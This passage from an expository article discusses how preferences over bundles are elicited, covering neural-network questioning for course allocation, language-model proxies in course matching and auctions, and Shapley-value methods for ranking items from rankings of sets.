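If both say no, the heirs agree about which side of every possible split is better, so no division of all four items is envy-free. The executor can stop asking without learning whether Ann prefers {b} to {c, d}.

The same idea works when answers are uncertain. A question's *expected value of information* is how much its answer should improve the decision on average. This value is zero if the decision will be the same whatever the answer. Finding the best question is hard because there can be so many to compare. If a schedule is any five of 25 courses, there are 53,130 schedules and about 1.4 billion pairs to ask about. Soumalias and colleagues note that calculating the value of each pair is impractical at this scale.

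Their 2022 system uses the scores and adjustments that a student enters in Course Match to train a small neural network to predict the value of any schedule. It then asks her which of two schedules she prefers, retrains the network in less than a second and picks the next pair. She can stop at any time. The system keeps a ranked list of schedules and chooses pairs to find where a new one belongs, so one answer often settles several comparisons.

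A network that takes a whole schedule as its input can learn interactions among three or more courses, which adjustments for pairs can't express. But the type that Soumalias and colleagues use is built so that an extra course never lowers a schedule's value, so it would misrepresent a student who would rather have a free afternoon than another course.

### Language models that ask and answer

Answering even ten questions about schedules takes some effort. In *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment*, Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues (2025) let the student write a single description of what she wants, such as compact days and no two courses on similar material. A language model uses it to answer the comparison questions for her.

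In *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies* (Huang, Lock and colleagues, 2025), a language model instead questions a bidder in an auction of six items and bids on her behalf. An interaction is one exchange between the bidder and the model. The table compares the results of all three projects.

| Method | Baseline | Result | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten comparison questions (Soumalias and colleagues, 2022) | Course Match | Average student 7–11% better off, worst-off student 17–29% | Simulated students, with error rates from a laboratory experiment |
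| One description, with a model answering the questions (Soumalias and colleagues, 2025) | The student's initial scores and adjustments | Schedule worth 19.3% more, against 14.2% with 20 questions that the student answers | Simulated students, with descriptions by a language model |
| A model that questions bidders (Huang and colleagues, 2025) | A classical go-between, which needs ten interactions to reach 75% of the best total value | Two interactions to reach 75% | 27 simulated bidders, in groups of three |

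None of these tests involved real people's preferences. The 2025 course study also did not limit places in courses, so every student could have any five. It therefore measured how well the system learned preferences, but not how well it would share out popular courses.

The descriptions in that study are a more serious concern. A language model wrote them from the simulated student's exact values, including which courses were complements or substitutes for her. A real student may forget to mention that two courses clash, or not notice until she sees them in the same schedule. The model that answered for the simulated student was right more than 71 per cent of the time, and the training method tolerates random mistakes. But a model with that overall accuracy could still be wrong about nearly every schedule that contains a clash the student forgot to mention.

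Huang and colleagues tested several versions of their go-between. The version in which the language model only chose the questions did about as well as the classical method. When the model also guessed the values of bundles it hadn't asked about, the number of interactions needed fell from about ten to four. Starting with one open question reduced it to two. This suggests that most of the improvement came from the guesses, which are unsupported comparisons unless the bidder's answers justify them.

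Such guesses may have been unusually good in this experiment because the same model, GPT-4o mini, served as both the go-between and the bidders. Another company's model assigned similar values to bundles when given the same descriptions of bidders, but people who fit those descriptions might value the bundles differently. Huang and colleagues leave tests with people to future work. They also propose switching to the classical method after ten rounds, so that the bidder's own answers gradually replace the guesses.

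A go-between that has learned the right values can still choose badly. *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (2026) tested small language models that pick a bid for a single item from a menu. They often failed to pick the best bid even when the values they had written down ranked it first, and their mistakes tended towards the highest bid on the menu. In tests based on eBay prices, with a fixed allowance for reasoning, wrong answers lost 7 to 17 per cent of what a calculator would have gained. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) also uses single-item auctions, where the experimenters assign the models' values and vary only the explanation of the rules. Both papers test whether a model can act on known preferences, so they don't show whether it can find out what someone wants from a bundle.

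### From sets back to items

Sometimes people need to rank items from a ranking of sets. A manager, for example, may know how well various teams have done and want to rank their members. Bernardi, Lucchetti and Moretti (2019), in *Ranking objects from a preference relation over their subsets*, choose properties that a method for this should have and prove that only one method has them all. They add that other settings may call for different properties, and so different methods.

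The choice of method can change who or what comes first. The shopper's ranking of single things puts the hat above either shoe. Another method ranks each item by its *Shapley value*, which is its average contribution over all the orders in which the items could join the set. The hat always adds 8. A shoe adds 1 if it arrives before the other shoe and 19 if it arrives after, which averages 10, so each shoe ranks above the hat.

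Moretti and Tsoukiàs (2011), in *Ranking Sets of Possibly Interacting Objects Using Shapley Extensions*, use the Shapley value to decide which set rankings respect an item ranking. They call a set ranking a *Shapley extension* if, for every choice of numbers that represents it, the Shapley values order the items as the one-item sets do. Every responsive ranking is a Shapley extension, and so are some rankings with complements, but the shopper's ranking is not. The condition can't replace questions about sets, because many set rankings satisfy it for the same item ranking and it doesn't show which one a person holds.

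Recovering an item ranking can also show whether item scores fairly summarize what someone wants. A designer can ask the person to rank a sample of sets, find the item scores that best fit her answers, and see which comparisons those scores predict incorrectly. For someone like the shopper, no scores will fit perfectly.

The number of errors can be a poor guide to how much they matter. Scores of 8 for the hat and 10 for each shoe agree with the shopper on 26 of the 28 pairs of sets, and so do scores of 10 for the hat and 9 for each shoe. But with the first scores, the system gives her a single shoe when she may take one thing, and with the second, it gives her the hat and one shoe when she may take two. The designer should therefore check the scores on the choices the system will have to make.
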